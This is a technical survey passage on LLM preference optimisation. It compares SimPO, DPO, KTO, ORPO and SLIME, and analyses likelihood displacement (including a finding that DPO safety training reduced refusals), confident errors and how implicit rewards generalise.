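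Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO does not explicitly address honesty. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, SimPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 51.7 to 60.7, slightly more than DPO did. The researchers suspect that the preference data contained examples that rewarded truthfulness, in which case the gain would come more from the labels than from the loss.

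### Which parts of the loss help

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for SimPO with one part removed and for DPO with the same part added.

| Training | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO with $\gamma = 0$ | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |
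| DPO with a target margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |

Length normalisation matters most. Meng and colleagues found that without it, the policy wrote long, repetitive text and assigned the preferred response a lower average log-probability than the other when the preferred response was shorter. The correlation between average log-probability and length was 0.82 without normalisation and 0.34 with it. DPO's correlation was in between, at 0.59, because dividing by the reference model's probability cancels part of the effect of length.

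On Mistral-7B Base, DPO with length normalisation came within half a point of SimPO, so removing the reference model may have contributed almost nothing there. Preferred responses in that dataset tended to be longer than rejected ones. In the Instruct data, the two had similar lengths, and length normalisation made DPO worse. However, Zhao and colleagues gained 2.4 points from length normalisation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had also written its own response pairs, so length bias in the data is not the whole explanation.

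The target margin $\gamma$ helps SimPO but not DPO, as Zhao and colleagues also found. This fits the view that $\gamma$ substitutes for the reference model, which DPO already has. On Mistral-7B Instruct, though, removing the margin lowered SimPO's score by only 1.2 points, which is within the noise.

As Meng and colleagues raised the margin $\gamma$ from 0 to 2.4, the policy ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. The average log-probability of preferred responses also dropped. *SimPER* (2025), a later method, tries to prevent this by training on perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-probability. *SimPER* reports that this keeps the dispreferred responses from dominating the gradient.

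### Training without a KL term

SimPO's loss does not refer to the starting model, so in principle the policy could drift arbitrarily far from it, as long as it separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones. Meng and colleagues argue that three things prevent this in practice: a small learning rate, preference data that cover many kinds of task, and the tendency of large models to learn new data without forgetting old skills. They measured the KL divergence from the starting model while training Mistral-7B Base and found it reasonably small, at most about 0.6 for both SimPO and DPO. A higher $\beta$ reduced the divergence for both methods, though more for DPO.

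Meng and colleagues took these measurements on preferred responses from a held-out dataset. RLHF's penalty applies to the policy's own responses, where drift does the most harm, so low values on text it didn't generate are only partly reassuring. They concede that a model trained with SimPO could reach a low loss while producing degenerate text, although they never saw this with proper tuning.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) says that SimPO can't be trained to convergence, because it has no reference policy to prevent overfitting. DPO can't be trained to convergence either when every pair has a single label, since its optimal margin is then infinite. SimPO didn't collapse when Zhao and colleagues trained it for three epochs instead of one. Its length-controlled win rate hardly changed, from 48.0% to 48.4%, while DPO's rose from 38.0% to 43.7%.

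The learning rate mattered more than the original paper suggested. After Meng and colleagues released their Llama-3 models, users reported that the models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. The team then retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at several learning rates, and later applied SimPO to Google's Gemma-2-9B-it.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
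|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate $4\times10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, $5\times10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, $1\times10^{-6}$ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, before | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| DPO | 67.8 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| SimPO, $6\times10^{-7}$ | 71.7 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| SimPO, $8\times10^{-7}$ (released) | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
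| SimPO, $1\times10^{-6}$ | 71.0 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

The released Llama-3 model won twice as many comparisons as before but lost 21 points on GSM8K. Halving the learning rate preserved nearly all of the GSM8K score and about two-thirds of the gain in win rate. Gemma 2 showed no such trade-off, and Meng and colleagues don't know why. A learning rate that is safe for one model may therefore damage another, and chat benchmarks alone won't show it.

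In the SimPO paper's main experiments, SimPO lowered GSM8K scores in all four set-ups, by 5 to 18 points, while MMLU never fell by more than 1.5 points. DPO also lowered GSM8K scores, but by much less than SimPO on Mistral-7B Instruct and Llama-3-8B Base. Adding an SFT term to SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1, close to the original 68.7, but cut the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

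The 72.4% for Gemma was SimPO's best-known result in 2024. The model also rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, where it ranked highest among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. But much of the improvement came from the data. Gemma generated up to five responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model, ArmoRM, was used to pick the best and worst. DPO on the same kind of data reached 67.8%, more than three-quarters of the improvement, and on Arena-Hard the two methods were nearly equal, with 58.9% for DPO and 59.1% for SimPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, switching from PairRM to ArmoRM raised SimPO's win rate by 9 points and DPO's by 8, although the team also changed SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

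### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Meng and colleagues offered no derivation of SimPO from a reinforcement learning objective, and listed the lack of theory as a limitation. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) had most of the answer, and Çağatan and Akgün applied it to SimPO. They start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied:

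$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy, and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. This is RLHF's objective with the reference model removed, and the steps of DPO's derivation give

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}, \qquad r(x,y) = \alpha\log\pi^*(y\mid x) + \alpha\log Z(x)$$

The partition function cancels between two responses, as before, and leaves SimPO's loss without the length normalisation or the margin.

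The optimum is the same as DPO's with a reference model that assigns every response the same probability. In the three-response example used to derive DPO, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the probabilities become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, compared with 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 under DPO. A uniform reference is a strange choice for real text, because nearly all token strings are gibberish. With $\alpha = 1$ and $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, a sensible response would need a reward about 1,080 higher than gibberish to be as likely as all the gibberish combined. SimPO avoids this problem only because training starts from a competent model and the preference pairs contain no gibberish.

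Çağatan and Akgün describe the length normalisation and the margin as practical additions that do not follow from the theory. That undersells the normalisation. If we divide the entropy term by length too, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi^*(y\mid x) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x) - \frac{\beta}{|y|}$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is a constant for each prompt, which cancels. The last term doesn't cancel when the lengths differ, but with $\beta = 2$ and responses of 100 and 50 tokens, it changes the difference in rewards by only 0.02. The margin still has no such justification.

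### Trying the same objective online

If SimPO works offline, the objective behind it might also work in online training. Çağatan and Akgün tested this on TL;DR summaries with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained a reward model and used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs no value network. Some runs used the usual KL penalty, and others replaced it with the length-normalised entropy bonus.

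With the KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. With the entropy bonus, every model over-optimised at that rate or was already failing at lower ones, with the learned reward rising while the summaries got worse. At $10^{-7}$ the 1-billion-parameter model improved on its SFT starting point, but it did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point, even at $5\times10^{-8}$. The largest model was stable at $10^{-7}$.

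Comparing the two regularisers shows what is missing:

$$-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = -\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a term that lowers the reward for text to which the reference model assigns low probability. Suppose the policy generates a garbled summary with an average log-probability of −3 per token under the policy and −8 under the reference model. The entropy bonus alone adds $3\beta$ per token to the reward, while the full KL penalty subtracts $5\beta$. Using only the entropy bonus would therefore reward the policy for becoming less predictable without keeping it close to normal text.

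Two further tests support this explanation. Restricting PPO-style clipping to a range of $10^{-4}$ did not stabilise the 2.8-billion-parameter model, so large individual updates were probably not the cause. Reversing the sign of the entropy term, so that it rewards predictable text, let the smallest model train stably at $10^{-6}$ but did not stabilise the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Each configuration was run only once, so the odd result that the middle-sized model did worst may be due to chance.

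Çağatan and Akgün also ran ordinary offline SimPO on Pythia 1B. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which suits DPO, it over-optimised at every margin from 0 to 2, and more so at larger margins. It worked well at $2\times10^{-7}$. They suggest that fixed data, a moderate margin and a low learning rate together substitute for a reference model, and that fixed data no longer provides protection once the policy trains on its own samples.

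## Why preferred responses can become less likely

DPO and SimPO train on the difference between two responses' rewards, so neither loss requires the preferred response to become more likely. In practice, the average log-probability of the preferred responses often falls along with the training loss, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. This differs from low ranking accuracy, because a policy can rank every pair correctly while both responses become less likely.

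Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and DPO reaches a margin of 3 on a pair, which gives a loss of 0.049. The log-ratio of the preferred response must then be 30 nats above that of the dispreferred one. Training can produce this gap by raising the log-probability of the preferred response by 15 nats and lowering that of the dispreferred response by 15. Lowering the preferred response by 10 nats and the dispreferred one by 40 gives the same loss.

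In the second case, the preferred response is about 22,000 times less likely than before. If it has 100 tokens, each has lost only about 10% of its probability on average. Other responses must have gained probability, since the total is always 1. It may have gone to a reworded version of the same answer, to a better answer, or to something nobody compared, like response C in the earlier coverage example. DPO's loss is the same whichever of these gained it.

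### How lowering one response can lower the other

If every response had its own parameter, training on one pair could only raise the probability of the preferred response. A language model instead turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector and the hidden embedding. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

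Training a model to favour "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, −1) for "Never" and (−1, 2) for "Yes", and the hidden embedding starts at (4, 2). "No" minus "Never" is (0, 1), so each step adds 1 to the embedding's second coordinate.

| Steps | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss, $\beta = 0.1$ |
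|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Subtracting the two vectors cancels the negativity that "No" and "Never" share. This leaves only the second coordinate, where "Yes" happens to have the highest value.

The example leaves out one effect. Training also changes the token vectors themselves, which pushes the preferred token up, so displacement occurs only when the effect through the hidden embedding is stronger. For a single pair of one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that the log-probability of the preferred token falls faster the larger this quantity is:

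$$\langle W_w, W_l\rangle + \sum_{z\neq y_w,y_l}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\, W_w - W_l\rangle$$

Here $W_w$, $W_l$ and $W_z$ are the vectors of the preferred token, the dispreferred token and any other token $z$, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. The first term is large when the preferred and dispreferred tokens are similar. The second is large when the vectors of likely alternatives point in the direction of the update, and those alternatives gain the most probability.

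The test used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Each DPO run followed one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens and used a single prompt with one pair of one-word answers. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
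|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", also variants of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", also variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", also variants of "sure" |

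These figures come from the worst point of each run, so the final probabilities may have been higher. Earlier work had blamed the drop on limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples, or responses with many tokens. The experiment still shows that none of these is necessary, because the drop occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single pair of one-token responses. IPO gave similar results.

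### Longer responses and shared tokens

When two responses begin with the same words, DPO's loss doesn't train the model on those words, because their log-probabilities are identical and cancel. The problem arises in words after the first difference. If the preferred answer says "9, because" and the rejected one says "11, because", training raises the probability of "because" after the 9 and lowers it after the 11. The two contexts are nearly the same, so their hidden embeddings are similar and each update partly undoes the other.

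Razin and colleagues derive a formula for longer responses in which each pair of positions, one from each response, contributes the similarity of the two hidden embeddings times a coefficient between −2 and 2. When the embeddings are similar, a positive coefficient lowers the probability of the preferred response. Suppose both responses continue with the same token, which has a probability of 0.6, and a single alternative has the other 0.4. The coefficient is then 0.32. If the responses take different branches of a 50–50 choice, the coefficient is −0.5, and lowering the probability of one branch raises that of the other. On common preference datasets, the coefficients were mostly positive.

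Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, proposed a different mechanism, which they call the squeezing effect. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, the second is preferred, and the last is dispreferred. One gradient step of size 1 on the scores, taken only to lower the last token's probability, changes the probabilities to 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The token that was already most likely becomes more likely, and all the others become less likely, including the preferred one.

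But DPO also pushes the preferred token up. With both pushes, its probability rises from 30% to 54%. Razin and colleagues prove that the upward push always outweighs the downward one in the setting that Ren and Sutherland analysed, with single-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding. Squeezing alone therefore can't explain the falls in the table. It may still matter for longer responses, where the two pushes apply after different preceding text and no longer cancel exactly.

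### Finding the pairs responsible

Setting all the coefficients to 1 gives the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the dispreferred response. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood, and computing it takes one forward pass over the data.

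To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by their score and trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on separate groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. In every model, the likelihood of preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores. Preferred responses became more likely in the groups with the lowest scores. In *Smaug*, Pal and colleagues (2024) had shown in controlled settings that pairs whose responses differ by only a few edits can cause displacement. In this broader test, however, neither edit distance nor the similarity of the two responses' final hidden embeddings was a useful predictor of displacement.

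Part of the score's success may come from length. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, a pair with 100 preferred and 150 dispreferred tokens would score 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000. Swapping the lengths would give −7,500. High-scoring pairs tended to have longer dispreferred responses. The comparison did not include length difference as a predictor. For filtering data, Razin and colleagues used a version that averages the embeddings instead of adding them.

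### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Their most worrying experiment used unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were always preferred to non-refusals, and PairRM chose the preferred response when both had the same label. Each model was then trained with DPO on its own pairs.

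Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on test prompts fell similarly. Both models had already refused most prompts, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", the update had to separate two similar responses, and probability moved to answers that complied.

It is unlikely that the models learned to comply because PairRM favoured the more accommodating of two refusals, since breaking ties at random gave similar results. Training only on pairs where neither response was a refusal also reduced refusals. That drop can't come from probability moving away from preferred refusals, because those pairs contained none. Learning to write compliant text may have contributed.

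Razin and colleagues don't claim this happens everywhere, and DPO has improved many chat models. Their dataset was also unusual because it contained only unsafe prompts, mostly with near-duplicate labels. But a developer who runs further safety training on an already cautious model would easily produce similar data.

### When a fall is harmless

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues) traces the fall to the SFT stage. If SFT has already trained the model on the preferred responses, they are roughly typical samples from the reference model. As shown earlier, the average implicit reward of such samples must fall as soon as the policy moves away from the reference model. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models without SFT, so SFT is not a necessary cause, but this doesn't mean that the fall after SFT is a fault.

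Even the optimal policy can make preferred responses less likely than they were under the reference model. In the three-response example used to derive DPO, A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose pairs of different responses are sampled from the reference model and labelled with Bradley-Terry probabilities. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives C more than 99.9% of the time, and the log-probability of the preferred responses in the data falls by 5.8 nats on average. It falls because B is labelled as preferred whenever it beats A, but the optimal policy moves almost all of B's probability to C. At $\beta = 1$, the log-probability of the preferred responses rises by 0.23 nats on average.

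The size of the fall in a preferred response's probability is therefore a poor guide to whether the fall does harm. In the single-token tests, the largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03 on Llama-3-8B, mostly moved probability from "Yes" to other spellings of "yes". Gemma-2B's much smaller fall, from 0.65 to 0.44, moved some of it to the opposite answer. Razin and colleagues call a fall benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Log-probabilities on the training pairs can't show which has happened, so finding out requires sampling from the policy before and after training and judging the new responses.

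The harm also depends on the task. An open question has many good answers, so if one becomes less likely, the model can easily give another. A mathematics problem may have only one correct result, and shifting probability away from it almost always does harm. Razin and colleagues suggest that this explains DPO's declines on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, though a lower score alone doesn't establish the cause.

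### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term on the preferred responses, as ORPO does. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a 100-token response, DPO initially multiplies the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability by 0.05. An SFT term with a weight of 1, averaged over the tokens, adds 0.01 to this multiplier. DPO's contribution shrinks as the margin grows, while the SFT term's stays at 0.01 and is the larger of the two once the margin passes 2.2. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop. However, the term also trains the policy to keep imitating the dataset even when it could write something better, and adding one cut SimPO's win rate by 12 points in the test described earlier.

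A narrower penalty applies only when the preferred response falls below its probability under the reference model. DPO-Positive, the method in *Smaug*, does this by subtracting an extra term inside DPO's logistic function:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \lambda\beta\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

If the log-probability of the preferred response has fallen by 10 nats and that of the dispreferred response by 40, a $\lambda$ of 5 changes the value inside the logistic function from 3 to −2, and the loss rises from 0.05 to 2.13. This discourages the fall but doesn't prevent it, because lowering the dispreferred response by 90 nats instead of 40 brings the value back to 3.

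Filtering the data removes the pairs that cause displacement instead of counteracting their effect. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. DPO on this subset raised refusal rates by more than DPO with an SFT term on all the data. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. The filter mostly kept pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, so a developer with refusal labels might get much of the benefit without computing embeddings. Razin and colleagues also got good results, with no displacement, from training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models. They did not test whether filtering helps with general instruction following.

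Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine several safeguards in one loss without a reference model:

$$-\lambda_w\bar\ell_w + \lambda_l\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in y_l}\big[\mathrm{softplus}(-\ell_t-\delta)^p\big] + \lambda_d\max(0,\,m_h-\Delta)\,\sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta-m_s)\big)$$

Here $\bar\ell_w$ is the average log-probability per token of the preferred response, $\ell_t$ is the log-probability of one token in the dispreferred response, $\Delta$ is the difference between the two averages, and $\mathrm{softplus}(z) = \log(1+e^z)$. The first term is an SFT term. The second penalises low probabilities for the dispreferred tokens, because many of them are ordinary grammar that the model still has to produce. At the published settings, the penalty is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 50%, 0.2 at 10% and 2.1 at 1%. The third term pushes the two averages apart until the preferred response leads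 by 1.5 nats per token, then drops to zero.

The experiments compared the method with DPO and SimPO on three small models, using UltraFeedback for both SFT and preference training. The Arena-Hard scores use a different baseline from the one described earlier.

| Model | Benchmark | SFT | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
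| Qwen3-4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma3-4B | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME had the best MT-Bench score after preference training on every model, but its Arena-Hard results were within the margin of error of DPO's. Afanasyev and Iov take SimPO's collapse on Gemma as evidence that the model unlearned good responses. They report benchmark scores but no likelihoods, so poor settings could equally explain the collapse. They used one SimPO configuration for all three models, although SimPO's best margin varies widely. Removing the SFT term, the oldest remedy, from SLIME lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, a larger drop than removing any other part caused.

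### Which methods are exposed

The next table shows each loss for one pair of responses. Both responses have 100 tokens and start with an average log-probability of −0.8 per token. The KTO column is the sum of the losses for the two responses, with the reference point set to zero. DPO and KTO use $\beta = 0.1$, and SimPO uses $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$.

| Change in log-probability (preferred, dispreferred) | DPO | SimPO | KTO | ORPO, $\lambda = 0.1$ | ORPO, $\lambda = 1$ |
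|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.49 |
| +15, −15 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 1.11 |
| 0, −30 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.28 |
| −10, −40 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.39 |

DPO and SimPO are the most prone to this problem, because each method's loss is the same across the last three rows. Dividing by length doesn't prevent it in SimPO, whose preferred responses became less likely as Meng and colleagues raised the target margin. IPO can also make preferred responses less likely, but it stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses once the gap reaches its target.

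KTO scores each response separately, so a fall in the probability of a desirable response always raises that response's loss. The total loss still drops from 1.00 to 0.75 in the last row, so KTO discourages displacement but does not rule it out. Its gradient also shrinks when a desirable response has fallen far below the reference point, so the response recovers slowly.

ORPO's protection depends on $\lambda$. At 0.1, the last row has a higher loss than the starting point, so minimising the loss should not lead there, but at 1 it has a lower loss. This fits the earlier experiment in which preferred responses became more likely at 0.1 and less likely at 1. Razin and colleagues left KTO and ORPO to future work, so the comparison here is based mainly on the form of the losses.

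### Do margin losses cause confident false answers?

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues found many more confident errors in post-trained models than in base models. They attribute these errors to losses that keep increasing the margin between two candidate answers. They argue that when a model doesn't know a fact, DPO drives this margin towards infinity, which makes the model almost certain of its first token.

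The first step is right for pairs with a single label, but likelihood displacement shows why the second doesn't follow. The probability of the preferred name could fall from 1% to 0.5% while that of the dispreferred name falls towards zero. The margin between them would grow without limit, but the other 99.5% could remain spread over many names, so a large margin between two responses doesn't imply a large gap between the model's two most likely tokens.

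They measured how the number of these errors changed at each training stage of the public Tulu 3 models, which are based on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same questions and 0.95 threshold. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses answers that a program can check and has no pairwise margin.

| Stage | Confident wrong answers | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
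| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| After SFT | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 13% |

DPO accounts for 46% of the increase, more than either of the other stages. But more than half came from stages that don't use a margin loss, so margin losses can't be the only cause.

In more controlled runs, Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, which began with 1,615 confident errors, on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs. After one epoch of DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, it had 1,630 or 1,641, depending on the run. The number fell to 1,595 at $\beta = 0.2$ and rose to 1,701 at $\beta = 0.05$. With SimPO, it was 1,687. These changes are much smaller than the tenfold to 35-fold differences between base and post-trained models.

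Repeating the same 3,000 pairs had a much larger effect. Confident errors reached 2,409 after eight epochs, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. By the tenth epoch the errors had dropped to 2,137, even though the gap between the top two tokens was still growing. A version of DPO with a cap on the margin ended with 1,480 errors and no loss of accuracy. This supports limiting the margin in long runs, but the cap also stops training on any pair that reaches it, so it works partly like early stopping. Stopping ordinary DPO after one epoch had avoided nearly all of the increase in confident errors.

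Two of the paper's tables are also inconsistent. In one, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% in the base version to 41.6% in the instruct version, while in the other it rises on both of the benchmarks that make up the total. The base model has 97 confident errors in the first table and 63 in the second. Huang and colleagues don't report how the likelihood of preferred responses changed, so their results can't connect confident errors to displacement. Fairly strong evidence shows that post-training as a whole increases confident errors, and prolonged DPO on a small dataset can add to them, but margin losses haven't been shown to be the main cause.

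## How the implicit reward generalises and is over-optimised

Rafailov and colleagues left two questions open when they introduced DPO: how well its implicit reward generalises to unfamiliar text compared with a separate reward model, and what over-optimisation (a fall in true quality while the learned reward keeps rising) looks like without a separate reward model. The questions are connected because DPO treats its policy as the best policy for its implicit reward, so if that reward overrates a response, the policy produces it too often.

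### The policy as a reward model

Implicit reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. It differs from ranking accuracy, which does not use the reference model.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with explicit reward models. They trained both from the same three language models, each time on one of three datasets: UltraFeedback, Helpful and Harmless, or conversations from Chatbot Arena. They then tested each model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the three training sets.

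| Model | Own dataset, explicit | Own dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.5 | 73.4 | 64.0 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 77.8 | 78.8 | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.6 | 77.8 | 67.3 | 64.1 |

The implicit and explicit reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. Across the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead by 1 to 5 points for all nine combinations of language model and training set. The gap varied with the training set. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, Gemma-2B's implicit reward was 5 points behind after training on Helpful and Harmless but 1 point ahead after training on Chatbot Arena.

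Two further tests with Gemma-2B each changed only one thing. In the first, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles. In the second, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but Llama-3-8B wrote the responses. The implicit reward did worse in both. The second test is closer to what happens during preference training, when the policy's responses drift away from those in the dataset.

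Lin and colleagues also measured how the difference affects iterative DPO, where the policy generates new responses, a reward model selects the best and worst of them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. Gemma-2B began with a length-controlled win rate of 5.9% against GPT-4, and ordinary DPO raised it to 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% when an explicit reward model selected the pairs, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward was used. The result comes from a single small model, but it suggests that a few points of accuracy can matter a good deal.

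### Why wording misleads the implicit reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a model can recognise good responses without being able to write them. This counts against one explanation for the gap, which is that a DPO policy has to write good responses as well as recognise them, and writing is harder. The implicit reward depends only on how much a response's probability has changed. At $\beta = 0.1$, making a response $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely raises its reward by 1. A correct answer that starts with a probability of $10^{-30}$ can therefore get a higher score and still be far too unlikely for the policy to produce.

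They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. For a policy trained from Pythia-1B, the implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit reward model's 98.0%. The same policy generated no correct routes.

Razin, Lin and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the implicit reward's greater sensitivity to wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden embedding of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the exact tokens.

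Suppose the hidden embeddings stay fixed and every response is a single token. Training a policy to favour "Yes" over "No" changes only the vectors of those two tokens. "Sure" and "Nope" keep their vectors, so their log-probabilities shift by the same amount and their implicit rewards stay equal. Razin, Lin and colleagues prove that in this setting, accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50% however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can still rank the new pair correctly if the embeddings separate agreement from disagreement.

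With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than chance. Suppose training a model to prefer "Yes, I agree" to "No, I disagree" raises the probability of "agree" after "Yes, I" from 0.5 to 0.8, and lowers that of "disagree" after "No, I" from 0.5 to 0.2. If the only alternatives are "concur" after "Yes, I" and "object" after "No, I", the probability of "concur" falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and that of "object" rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Counting only the last word, at $\beta = 0.1$ the reward is −0.09 for "concur" and +0.05 for "object", so it wrongly ranks "No, I object" above "Yes, I concur".

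One experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, trained four small models to favour agreement, and tested them on paraphrases. Explicit and implicit rewards were both perfectly accurate on the original wording. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only 2% of the time. The models had only eight responses to learn from, though, so memorising the wording was enough to fit the data.

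The next table shows results from more realistic tests, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. RewardMATH is a dataset of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
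| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row is the strongest evidence for the explanation, because the implicit reward fell to chance even though the subject stayed the same. The UltraFeedback results are less clear, because paraphrasing and translation lowered the explicit models' scores by 9 points and the implicit rewards' scores by only 4, which narrowed the gap. Razin, Lin and colleagues reply that held-out responses already differ in wording from the training responses. They leave open why the implicit reward did better on mathematics and code after training on chat.

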